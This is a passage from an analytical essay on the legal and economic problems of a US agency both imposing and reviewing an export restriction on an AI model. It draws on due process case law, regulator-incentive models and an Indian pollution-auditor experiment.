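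The justices held, five to three, that this violated due process. A judge may not sit in a case after "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" about the defendant. The majority worried that the judge might be "so psychologically wedded" to his earlier position that he would avoid appearing to have erred. The second phrase comes from *Withrow*, where the Court found that the medical board did not pose enough of this danger to violate due process.

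Pennsylvania argued that Castille's involvement had lasted only as long as it takes to read a page and a half. In the full opinion, on FindLaw, the justices responded by citing his election campaign, in which he reportedly said he had sent 45 people to death row. They added that he would have found it hard not to read the finding of misconduct as criticism of his former office. As under the accountants' codes, nobody had to prove that bias changed the result, and it did not matter whether Castille's vote had decided the case.

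A developer could compare Lutnick with Castille, because Lutnick personally signed both the order and its withdrawal. That argument is stronger than any Larkin had, but I doubt it would win. Castille was a judge in a capital case, and the Court framed its rule for judges who had been prosecutors. *Withrow* still governs agencies. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* says that, largely because of *Withrow*, the accepted view for decades has been that an agency may investigate, charge and decide. Extending *Williams* to every agency head who approves a charge would unsettle much of the federal government.

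Due process also protects only what a person already has. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, judged the due process concerns negligible for a scheme in which developers would need government approval to release a model. They still advised regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and from when. Fable 5 was already on sale when the order arrived, so Anthropic had customers and revenue to lose, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and would have had a weaker due process claim.

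### The separation rule for agency staff

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review those actions. According to Justia's summary of *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, a 1950 deportation case, one of the Act's fundamental purposes was to reduce the harm from making one person both prosecutor and judge.

Under section 554(d) of Title 5 of the US Code, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise those who do, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators' supervision, or consult anyone about a disputed fact without giving all parties a chance to take part. If the rule had applied in June, staff who built the case for the order could not have advised Lutnick privately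 on whether to lift it.

The separation rule in section 554(d) covers only formal adjudication, in which another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing. Such a case resembles a trial, with parties, evidence and a presiding official whose neutrality Congress could protect. The rule does not apply to the many other decisions agencies make by letter, in meetings or by examining an application.

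Congress also exempted from section 554 any decision that rests solely on inspections or tests, presumably because measurements leave less to argue about. That assumption is doubtful for AI models, since testers choose which attacks to try, how long to spend on them and what counts as a success. The section also excludes military and foreign affairs functions, and its separation rule does not cover applications for initial licences.

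The most relevant exemption covers "the agency" itself and the members of the body that runs it. An FTC commissioner can therefore vote to bring a complaint and later vote on whether the company broke the law, although a staff lawyer who worked on the complaint can't advise on the outcome. Somebody has to be responsible for both the agency's enforcement and its decisions, and strictly separating the two at the top would amount to creating two agencies. But the rule therefore protects junior officials from each other's influence and not from their superior's. Even if section 554(d) had governed the June order, Lutnick could probably have signed both letters.

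### How the export-control route works

Developers have less protection under export control than under ordinary agency procedure. The Commerce Department first decides that certain exports are too risky. According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic relied on a BIS regulation about diversion to military intelligence users and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

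The department then sends the letter privately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation, as Rozenshtein explains. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public rules often follow the letters. The Anthropic order was far broader because it covered every foreign national anywhere. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this breadth odd because the section the department cited concerns specific countries and military uses.

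A company that receives a letter can stop exporting or apply for a licence, and other departments help review the application. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for the approved users instead of granting a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his letter of 26 June, which said that "a license will no longer be required" for them. The decision to lift the restrictions, like the order imposing them, therefore apparently bypassed review by other departments.

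Anyone who wants a court to examine either decision then runs into section 4821 in the US Code's *Title 50*. It exempts export-control functions from almost all of the APA:

- the notice-and-comment procedure for new rules
- the hearing requirements, including the separation rule in section 554(d)
- sections 701 to 706, which let people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court.

The exceptions concern penalties for violations, so a company accused of breaking an export order may have procedural rights that a company receiving such an order lacks.

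A National Academies Press volume notes that the Export Administration Act of 1979 already exempted the Commerce Department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and that no other major export-control statute did so. The exemption is easier to defend for a shipment of machine tools to a suspect buyer than for a product the public already uses, because the evidence about the shipment may be secret and delay may defeat the purpose of controlling it.

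### What a developer can still argue

A developer can still bring claims that do not depend on the APA. Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon gives some idea of how strong these claims are. It challenged the supply-chain-risk designation and orders barring federal agencies and defence contractors from dealing with the company. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case in the company's favour (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

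| Claim | What the challenger must show | Open against an export order? | Result against the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary decision, under the APA | The agency had no reasonable basis for its decision | No, because of section 4821 | Anthropic won |
| Retaliation, under the First Amendment | Officials acted to punish protected speech | Yes | Anthropic won |
| No chance to respond, under the Fifth Amendment | The government took something protected without fair process | Yes | Anthropic won |
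| Action beyond legal authority ("ultra vires") | The action was clearly unlawful, and the agency offered no adequate remedy | Yes, but difficult | Anthropic lost |

The lack of an APA claim is a serious loss because it is the claim that tests an agency's reasons. The Pentagon had to produce the record behind its designation, and its whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The judge found the designation arbitrary. Without that kind of review, a developer could struggle to find out why the Commerce Department rejected its repair, and even more to persuade a court that the rejection was unreasonable.

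The two constitutional claims that succeeded might be harder to win over the June order. The judge found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency that would excuse it from hearing Anthropic first, but the Commerce Department could cite Amazon's report and the model's existing public use to show urgency. The retaliation claim depends on motive, and the judge relied on officials' words and conduct that did not fit a real fear of sabotage. The administration's hostility towards Anthropic in June would be relevant, but an outside warning about a specific weakness gives the government a better alternative explanation. Neither claim directly addresses the double role, because both challenge the order, not the choice of who reviews it.

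The argument that the department exceeded its authority depends on whether using a hosted model is an "export". Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Rozenshtein, however, suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed for a cyberattack.

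The critics would have a good chance of winning an ordinary APA case, but the developer would probably have to bring an ultra vires claim, where doubt about the law may not be enough. *Bypassing Agency Adjudication* (2026) explains that ultra vires review traditionally required a clearly unlawful action and an inadequate remedy within the agency, and that modern courts further limit when a challenger may sue. Rozenshtein, a critic of the order, calls its legal framework "facially plausible". A department can therefore act on a debatable reading of its powers with less risk of losing in court than most agencies face.

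One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the order on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). No court ruled on the order. The case was dismissed after access to the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, Spencer Fane.

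That outcome shows another advantage of controlling both the restriction and its removal. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* explains that federal courts decide only live disputes. A department that fears losing can therefore lift its order and leave the challenger with little to sue about. Courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant could easily resume the conduct, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a customer whose product works again has little reason to keep paying lawyers.

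A government request is even harder to challenge than an order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that Trump's executive order of 2 June invoked no statute, and argues that courts would have blocked a compulsory approval scheme that lacked a statutory basis. A voluntary scheme avoids that problem. Suits under the Administrative Procedure Act also require a final agency action, and OpenAI would have had trouble showing that a request to hold back GPT-5.6 was one.

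### A statute that splits the roles

Congress can require more separation than the Constitution does, as it did for workplace safety. As the US Supreme Court described in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), a 1970 statute makes the Secretary of Labor responsible for writing safety standards, sending inspectors and issuing citations. An employer who contests a citation gets a hearing before an administrative law judge from the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. The commission may review the judge's ruling, and either side can then go to a court of appeals, which must accept the commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

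The split addresses the weakness in section 554(d). Supporters of the commission objected that an agency head who supervises investigations will be biased when reviewing their results, even if the agency carefully separates its staff. They therefore gave fact-finding to a body that the Labor Secretary does not control.

The dispute in *Martin* was about what the rules meant. An inspector found that CF&I Steel had given 28 employees respirators too loose to protect them from cancer-causing fumes, and the department fined the company $10,000. The commission cancelled the citation, concluding that the rule the inspector cited required only training and that a different rule covered fit. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the inspector admitted that he might have cited the wrong rule.

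The justices held unanimously that when the Secretary and the commission read an ambiguous rule differently and both readings are reasonable, courts should follow the Secretary's. The Secretary wrote the rules and sees far more cases than the commission, which hears only contested ones. Congress also wanted one official to answer for the programme. CF&I objected that this would let a prosecutor bend the rules to suit a case, but the justices thought it was enough that the commission and the courts could reject unreasonable readings. They limited the ruling to this statute. In 2019 the Court tightened the conditions for deferring to agencies' readings of their own rules, so the Secretary's advantage is probably smaller today.

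For AI models, the case shows how much separating the two roles depends on a written standard. Suppose an independent commission could decide whether a developer's filter worked, while the Commerce Department kept the power to define "worked". The commission could hold the department to a published threshold, but if the department had issued only a letter citing national security, it could accept every test result and still declare the repair inadequate. The workplace commission also reviews the inspector's original accusation, whereas in June the government's testers examined the repair. A developer who thinks an order was a mistake from the start needs someone independent to review the order too.

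### Lawful and sound decisions

The Commerce Department could therefore lawfully hold both roles, provided that it had authority over hosted models and officials did not act from a forbidden motive. But *Withrow* is poor evidence that such an arrangement works well. The presumption of honesty determines who has to prove bias in court. To support it, the justices appealed to a realistic view of human psychology and cited earlier cases and a legal treatise, but they did not rely on any measurement of how officials behave. They also called the objection to combined roles "substantial" and noted that Congress had answered it differently for different agencies. In *Williams*, the Court also accepted that statutes and professional codes can demand more than due process does.

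The law is also better at correcting a ban that lasts too long than the approval of a weak repair, because its rules are designed to protect the accused. A developer whose model stays banned too long has a reason to sue and can show a loss. If the department approves a weak repair, the developer will not complain, and a member of the public who fears a future cyberattack will struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

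## Economic models of an agency that reviews its own restriction

Lawsuits rarely correct the approval of a weak repair, so much depends on the agency's incentives. Economists model these by specifying what officials gain and lose from each choice and working out which one they would make. Such models cannot explain why the Commerce Department acted as it did in June, but they can identify when holding both roles does damage and when a second body would help.

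### When an agency lifts its order

Suppose an agency has taken a product off the market and the developer offers a remedy that works with probability p. If the agency lifts the order, the public gains a benefit B if the remedy works and suffers a harm H if it fails. An agency that cares only about the public lifts the order when the expected benefit, pB, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − p)H, which is when p is greater than H/(H + B). If H is 8 and B is 2, the threshold is 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold.

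Now give the agency two concerns of its own. Lifting the order costs it a, because people may conclude that it overreacted, and brings it relief c, because the complaints stop. It therefore lifts the order when pB − (1 − p)H − a + c is positive, which means

p > (H + a − c) / (H + B).

| Agency's concerns | a | c | Threshold for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Looking hasty | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
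| Ending the pressure | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |

The embarrassed agency in the second row rejects some remedies that the public would want. If a were greater than B, its threshold would rise above 1, and it would reject even a remedy that was certain to work. The pressured agency in the third row accepts remedies that are as likely to fail as to work. If a and c are equal, they cancel out, so an agency with two strong conflicts makes the same decisions as an impartial one. A run of sound decisions is therefore weak evidence that an agency has no conflict.

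The two concerns also change during a ban. Complaints mount as customers go without the product, so c tends to grow. Suppose a stays at 1 while c starts at zero and grows by 0.1 a day. With the same officials in charge, the agency's threshold is too strict at 0.9 on the first day, falls to the correct 0.8 after ten days, and is too lenient at 0.7 after twenty.

### What a test adds

The agency has to estimate p. Suppose that 60% of the remedies developers propose work, and that a tester passes 95% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 proposed remedies, 57 that work and 8 that don't will pass, so a remedy that has passed works with probability 57/65, or about 0.88. That is high enough for an impartial agency to lift the order.

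A double role can raise the 20% share of bad remedies that pass. Officials who ordered a restriction have already decided what the danger is. If they adopt that view, even unbiased testers will check the remedy against that danger and overlook others. Suppose this raises the share to 40%. A remedy that passes then has only a 0.78 chance of working, which is just below the threshold, so an impartial agency should keep the order in force even after a pass.

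A second tester helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent testers would both pass only 4% of the bad remedies, and a remedy that both pass works with probability 0.97. But at least one of them would reject nearly 10% of the good remedies, up from 5% with one tester. If the two make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing because they always agree.

The last column below shows the public's average gain from each proposed remedy if the agency lifts the order after a pass and keeps it after a failure. The gain would be zero if the agency never lifted the order.

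| Arrangement | Bad remedies that pass | Good remedies rejected | Chance that a passed remedy works | Average public gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| One tester who shares the agency's assumptions | 40% | 5% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Two independent testers, both must pass it | 4% | 10% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Two testers with partly shared errors, both must pass it | 12% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
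| Two testers with identical errors | 20% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Two independent testers, one pass is enough | 36% | under 1% | 0.81 | 0.05 |

In the fourth row, the second tester passes 60% of the bad remedies that the first passed. Real testers probably fall somewhere in this range, since they read the same research and try many of the same attacks. In June, both CAISI and the National Security Agency reportedly rejected Anthropic's first changes. The second rejection added more information if the two agencies ran separate tests, but neither has disclosed whether they did.

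The last row describes a developer who can shop around for a tester. If one pass is enough, adding a second tester removes almost all the value of the first, even though both are competent and independent.

Overlap between testers can help a government detect dishonesty. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) cites earlier work by Kofman and Lawarrée in which a government can use two agencies with correlated information to check on each other. If two testers should reach the same answer but report different ones, one may be hiding what it found. A government worried about dishonesty may therefore prefer testers who overlap, whereas one worried about honest mistakes wants testers who work differently.

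The agency's own concerns determine whether it acts on the result. The embarrassed agency keeps its order after a single pass, because the remedy then has an 88% chance of working and the agency requires 90%. It would lift the order after two independent passes. With a single tester, the pressured agency makes the same decisions as an impartial one. It lifts the order after a pass and keeps it after a failure, because a remedy that fails has only a 9% chance of working. Its leniency matters when the evidence is poor. It would accept a pass from the tester with the 40% error rate, and it would release the remedy on the initial 60% chance if it had no time for a test.

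In this example, an a of 0.8 is enough to make the agency ignore a pass, but c must exceed 7 for it to ignore a failure. This imbalance comes from the chosen numbers. With a larger B or a better test, an agency would have to be much more embarrassed to ignore a pass.

### Regulators who hide their mistakes

The formula takes a and c as given. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) explains where such concerns could come from, even among officials who want to do a good job. In Leaver's model, a regulator oversees a firm whose costs are either low or high. She should make a tough decision, such as reviewing the firm's prices, if costs are low, and a generous one if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator has only a signal that may be wrong. More able regulators get more accurate signals, and each regulator knows how able she is. She cares about making the right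 decision and about her reputation with professional peers or future employers. In Leaver's notation, she maximises u + δμ, where u is her satisfaction from a right decision, μ is the probability these observers assign to her being able, and δ is the weight she puts on their opinion.

The firm moves first by announcing when it will complain. It prefers generous decisions, so it threatens to publicise the facts after a tough decision and promises to keep quiet after a generous one. The official's peers therefore find out whether tough decisions were right, but not whether generous ones were.

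In a made-up example, abler regulators read the firm's costs correctly 90% of the time and weaker ones 60%, and peers start out thinking a regulator is equally likely to be either. If all regulators follow the evidence, a tough decision that proves right raises the probability peers give to her being abler to 60%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. A generous decision leaves it at 50%. If a regulator sees signs of low costs and is tough, she can expect an average of 56% if she is abler, which improves her reputation, but only 44% if she is weaker, so generosity would protect it. The weaker regulator starts to choose generosity despite signs of low costs once δ is more than about 3.3 times her satisfaction from a right decision.

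In equilibrium, weaker regulators sometimes follow the evidence and sometimes hide their weakness by being generous regardless of it. If they were always generous, peers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and weaker regulators would want to make some. The firm gets generous decisions more often than it should, without paying anyone.

If peers learned the truth only after generous decisions, the bias would reverse and weaker regulators would be too tough. The bias disappears if peers learn about both kinds of mistake, because a weaker regulator then can't avoid exposure by favoring one kind of decision. It also disappears if they learn about neither, because her decisions then don't affect her reputation. Leaver expects the bias to shrink as more informed groups with opposing interests speak up.

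An agency's bias in deciding whether to lift an AI suspension depends on which of its mistakes come to light. If it rejects a good remedy, the developer will complain loudly, which pushes officials towards lifting. If it allows a bad release, an attack may expose the mistake, which pushes them the other way, though this may take months and the attack may be hard to trace to the model. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears when both sides are silent. When officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, developers could still speak, so the public heard only the facts that developers chose to share.

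The regulator in Leaver's model makes a single new decision, whereas an official who reviews her own order also has an earlier decision to protect. Lifting the order can show that imposing it was a mistake, but refusing to lift it can expose a different mistake, so she will tend to choose whichever looks less damaging to her.

Leaver recommends independent public audits that report good decisions as well as bad ones, and support for groups likely to spot mistakes the firm won't mention. She also favours longer terms of office, because an official who will soon be looking for work cares more about what outsiders think. Leaver expresses this concern as δ = 1/((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1), where T is the term length and i is the official's discount rate. At a rate of 5%, δ is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.9 for a five-year one. If a right decision is worth 1 to the official, the extra year is enough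 to stop the weaker regulator in the example above from hiding. Her data on American utility commissions fit this prediction better than capture. CAISI had two directors in 2026 who each served far less than four years.

### Waiting for more evidence

Delay can also be sensible. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-edited the volume on capture discussed earlier, explains drug approval in the United States through the reputation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In his account, the agency learns about a drug gradually and has to decide when to stop learning. Approval is hard to undo because withdrawing a drug shows doctors, patients and Congress that the agency made a mistake. But while the agency waits, patients go without treatment, and companies and campaigners complain. The agency approves the drug once more evidence is no longer worth the wait.

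The option of a second test raises the bar for lifting the order. In the earlier example, the remedy works with probability 0.88 after one pass, and lifting the order at once gives the public an expected gain of 0.77. If the agency instead ran a second, independent test and lifted the order only if the remedy passed again, the expected gain would be 1.47, minus the loss from the delay. An agency with no interest in protecting its order should therefore wait if that loss is less than 0.70, even though the remedy has already cleared the threshold of 0.8. An observer thus cannot tell from a request for another test alone whether the agency is being cautious or defensive.

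Carpenter's account also explains some patterns that look like capture. An agency may approve drugs faster for diseases with well-organised patients because delay there brings more criticism, and it may need less time with a company it knows well. Neither pattern requires corruption, but the result can still be unfair to a small developer with an equally good product.

The case for waiting weakens when the agency can easily reverse its approval. A hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than a drug in thousands of pharmacies, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the June controls. If quick withdrawal halved the harm from a bad remedy, so that H fell from 8 to 4, the threshold for lifting would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. The lower threshold applies only if officials would use the power to reimpose controls. Concern for its reputation, which makes an agency slow to approve, can also make it slow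 to withdraw approval, because a second suspension would show that it had been wrong to lift the first.

The FDA's concern for its reputation gives it a reason to examine drugs carefully, which protects patients as well as officials. But such concern causes harm when the mistakes that damage an agency's reputation differ from those that hurt the public. Patients harmed by an approved drug are easy to identify, while those who would have benefited from a delayed one may never know it.

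### Dividing regulators to prevent collusion

The best-known economic argument for splitting regulators concerns bribery and similar favours, such as the promise of a future job. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) assumes that regulators are self-interested and could agree to hide what they know about a firm in return for a share of its gains. To prevent this, the government must reward truthful reports at least as well as the firm would reward silence, a requirement economists call a collusion-proofness constraint. These rewards cost the public money, so the best arrangement is the one that secures honest reports at the lowest cost.

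Laffont and Martimort find that dividing tasks and information among several regulators can reduce this cost. Hiriart and colleagues explain that each regulator has different information and does not know what the others have seen, which makes it harder for any of them to strike an efficient secret deal with the firm.

Suppose, in a simplified example that is not from the article, that hiding a regulator's evidence is worth either 10 or 4 to the firm, depending on what a second regulator has found. A single regulator with all the evidence knows the value and can demand all of it, so the government has to offer her 10 for honesty in the first case and 4 in the second. A regulator who sees only half the evidence doesn't know which case she is in. If she wants to be sure that the firm accepts, she can ask for only 4, so the government has to offer her only 4.

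The result depends on that caution. Laffont and Martimort prove it for "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. A bolder regulator might demand 10 and risk a refusal. In the example, this raises her expected gain if the chance that the evidence is worth 10 exceeds 40%. If that chance is 90%, her expected gain from bribery is 9, compared with 9.4 for the single regulator, so dividing the information achieves very little. The government may also have to pay a second regulator to stay honest.

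Hiriart and colleagues study a split closer to product safety, between a monitor who inspects a firm before any accident and one who investigates afterwards. The firm can save money by neglecting safety. An inspector who notices can cancel the reward the firm would otherwise receive for a clean record, so the firm may bribe her to keep quiet. If one body does both jobs, the firm can spread the bribe across every outcome, including an accident, which the same body would investigate. If a separate investigator might discover the bribe, the firm can safely pay only in the remaining cases and must pay more each time.

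Separation is cheaper for the government because larger bribes are harder to hide. Let S be the expected reward that the firm wants to protect, α the probability that no later investigation succeeds, and k(x) the value to the inspector of a bribe of x after the trouble of concealing it. To keep the inspector honest, the government must pay k(S) if one body does both jobs, but only αk(S/α) if two bodies do. If S is 4, α is 0.8 and k(x) is x − 0.05x², the government pays 3.2 with one body and 3.0 with two.

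Three changes remove or reduce the gain:

- If concealing a large bribe is proportionally no harder than concealing a small one, the two arrangements cost the same.
- If the firm can bribe the later investigator as well, the government has to pay both. Separation then wins only if early inspections are frequent enough.
- If the monitors are honest to begin with, it makes no difference whether one body or two does the work, and investigating after an accident is a waste of money.

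The condition about honest monitors matters most for June. An official who is too proud to admit a mistake is not hiding evidence to benefit the developer, and splitting her information with a colleague would not make her more willing to admit it. These two articles therefore support dividing the roles if the danger is capture, but offer little support if it is self-review.

The argument does carry over in one respect, since an inspector behaves better when someone else may later examine her work. If a separate body investigated every incident after a restriction ended, officials under pressure to lift an order would have to weigh their relief at ending the complaints, c, against the prospect of public blame for what that body might find. Canada made a change of this kind in aviation, according to Hiriart and colleagues. Its transport department set safety standards, ran airports, licensed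 airlines and investigated accidents until concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board.

### Paying people to take sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares two ways for a decision-maker to get evidence that takes effort to gather: hiring one neutral investigator, or hiring two partisans, as when a court hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. When an AI model is suspended, one line of inquiry looks for evidence that the remedy is dangerous, and the other looks for evidence that it is safe. The decision-maker keeps the ban if only evidence of danger is found and lifts it if only evidence of safety is found. If both or neither are found, the decision-maker chooses something in between, such as a release to approved users.

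Each inquiry costs K and finds evidence with probability x. Nobody can observe how hard an investigator worked, so pay can depend only on the decision. To motivate a neutral investigator, the decision-maker would have to pay a fee whenever the evidence leads to a decision other than the middle option. But a thorough investigator often finds evidence on both sides, which leads back to the middle. If x is 0.6, she earns the fee 60% of the time with one inquiry but only 48% of the time with two, so no fee, however large, would persuade her to do both.

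If x is 0.3 and each inquiry costs 1, a neutral investigator will do both only if the fee is at least about 8.3, which makes her expected pay 3.5 for work that costs her 2. Two advocates would do the same work for an expected total of 2. Each receives about 4.8 if their own side wins, and neither has a reason to avoid finding evidence that cancels the other's.

This suggests that an independent reviewer need not be neutral. A government worried about a biased reviewer might learn more from an office whose only job is to show that the remedy fails than from the neutral reviewer it would usually look for, because the developer is already trying to prove that the remedy works. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the argument to contracts that also pay for information. Under these contracts, partisan investigators still cost less than impartial ones,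 and the decision-maker still prefers to hear from two sides.

The argument requires a neutral decision-maker. If the official who signed the restriction also weighs the two cases, the better evidence goes to someone who may not want it. Both sides must also be able to afford to gather evidence. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, analyses two opponents who gather public evidence to influence a decision. When evidence costs one side more, that side collects less and the other collects more. In the paper's laboratory experiment, people behaved much as predicted and made mistakes about 15% of the time. A developer can test its own model at any time, while an outside office has to negotiate access and hire scarce experts. Unless the government offsets this advantage, most of the evidence will come from the developer.

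Advocates may also conceal evidence that hurts their case. This does little harm when the opponent can find the same evidence, but much more when only one side has the AI model's internal records. Requiring the developer to hand over its failed tests would matter at least as much as adding a second team of testers.

### What separation costs

Hiriart and colleagues treat setting up a second body as a fixed cost that the gain from separation must exceed. They also expect separate monitors to investigate more often than a single body would, which raises spending further. They think separation is most likely to be worthwhile in mature fields where inspection is routine and cheap, a description few people would apply to the testing of frontier AI models.

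Separate bodies can also coordinate badly. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models two regulators overseeing one firm that may neglect to cut its costs or may divert money to itself. When the regulators do not fully coordinate, together they monitor the firm more closely but set easier cost targets. The equivalent for an AI developer would be two offices that both demand documents and meetings, while neither insists on a strict pass mark. Coordination would solve this, but it would probably also lead the offices to share more of each other's assumptions.

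If both bodies must approve a remedy, each can demand something in return for its approval. Hiriart and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny in which several corrupt officials control one firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so that together they demand too much. Honest officials can also demand too much in total when each sets its own conditions. One might require a reporting system and another a promise about future models, and although each condition is reasonable, the combined burden might lead the developer to give up on the product. Hiriart and colleagues object that Shleifer and Vishny leave out what a government could do to limit this competition, such as setting deadlines or publishing a list of permitted conditions.

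A second body is not automatically neutral either. Estache and Martimort argue in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* that a government consists of many bodies, each with its own constituency and tools. A reviewer in a trade ministry might care about exports and one in an intelligence agency about secrecy, so each would have its own a and c.

The second body's powers matter as much as its independence. Suppose an impartial reviewer with a threshold of 0.8 can veto a decision to lift the restriction. The veto corrects the pressured agency, because a remedy now has to clear 0.8 instead of 0.5. It doesn't correct the embarrassed agency, which still refuses anything below 0.9 before the reviewer can act. To correct that agency, the reviewer needs the power to end the restriction over the agency's objection.

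Separation can also mean losing information. The officials who issued an order may know things about the danger that they can't or won't pass on, which would make the reviewer's test worse than theirs. Suppose an independent reviewer takes over the decision and passes 30% of bad remedies, where the agency's own testers passed 20%. For the embarrassed agency, a single pass was never enough, so the public gained nothing from proposed remedies. Under the reviewer, the public gains 0.18 on average, despite the poorer test. But the pressured agency, with its better testers, already produced a gain of 0.50, because it kept the order in force whenever a remedy failed. Replacing that agency with the independent reviewer would reduce the public's gain by 0.32.

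## Experiments on auditors and on people judging their own decisions

The examples in the last section rest on invented error rates and on the assumption that officials dislike admitting mistakes. Experiments have measured something close to both. In India, economists changed how factories hire their pollution auditors, which shows what happens when a company pays its own reviewer. Psychologists have asked people to give a neutral opinion after working for one side, and to decide the future of a project they had chosen themselves.

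### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The state's High Court set up the system because inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed false readings.

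Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

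- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

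If the colleges drew their visits independently, an auditor who invented the readings for ten visits had an 11% chance of escaping every check.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors in that system had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The low price of audits also suggests this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000.

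The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row assumes that auditors never failed a reading that met the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant | about 65% | about 14% |

These error rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where 60% of proposed remedies work and an impartial agency wants a 0.8 probability that a remedy works before it lifts an order. A remedy that passes has only a 0.70 chance of working if the tester passes every good remedy and 65% of bad ones, but a 0.91 chance if the tester passes every good remedy and 14% of bad ones.

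In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the new system attracting more honest firms does not fully explain the difference. The firms evidently knew how to take accurate readings, and took more of them when they no longer depended on the plant for their fee.

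Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so accurate reports helped mainly where the regulator was already willing to act on them.

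The trial can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Testing every combination of the four parts would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to measure anything well. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor who faces checks but still needs plants to hire him gains from a reputation for leniency, and one who receives a higher fee without checks can just keep the extra money. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. But all the new-system plants got accuracy pay at once, so anything else that changed for them then could also explain the jump.

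The trial is about reviewers paid by the party they review. CAISI is a government tester, and Anthropic neither chose it nor paid its staff, so the findings apply more directly to private AI auditors whom developers would hire. CAISI does need developers to give it access to their models, which is a weaker tie of the same kind, but the trial does not show how much such a tie distorts results.

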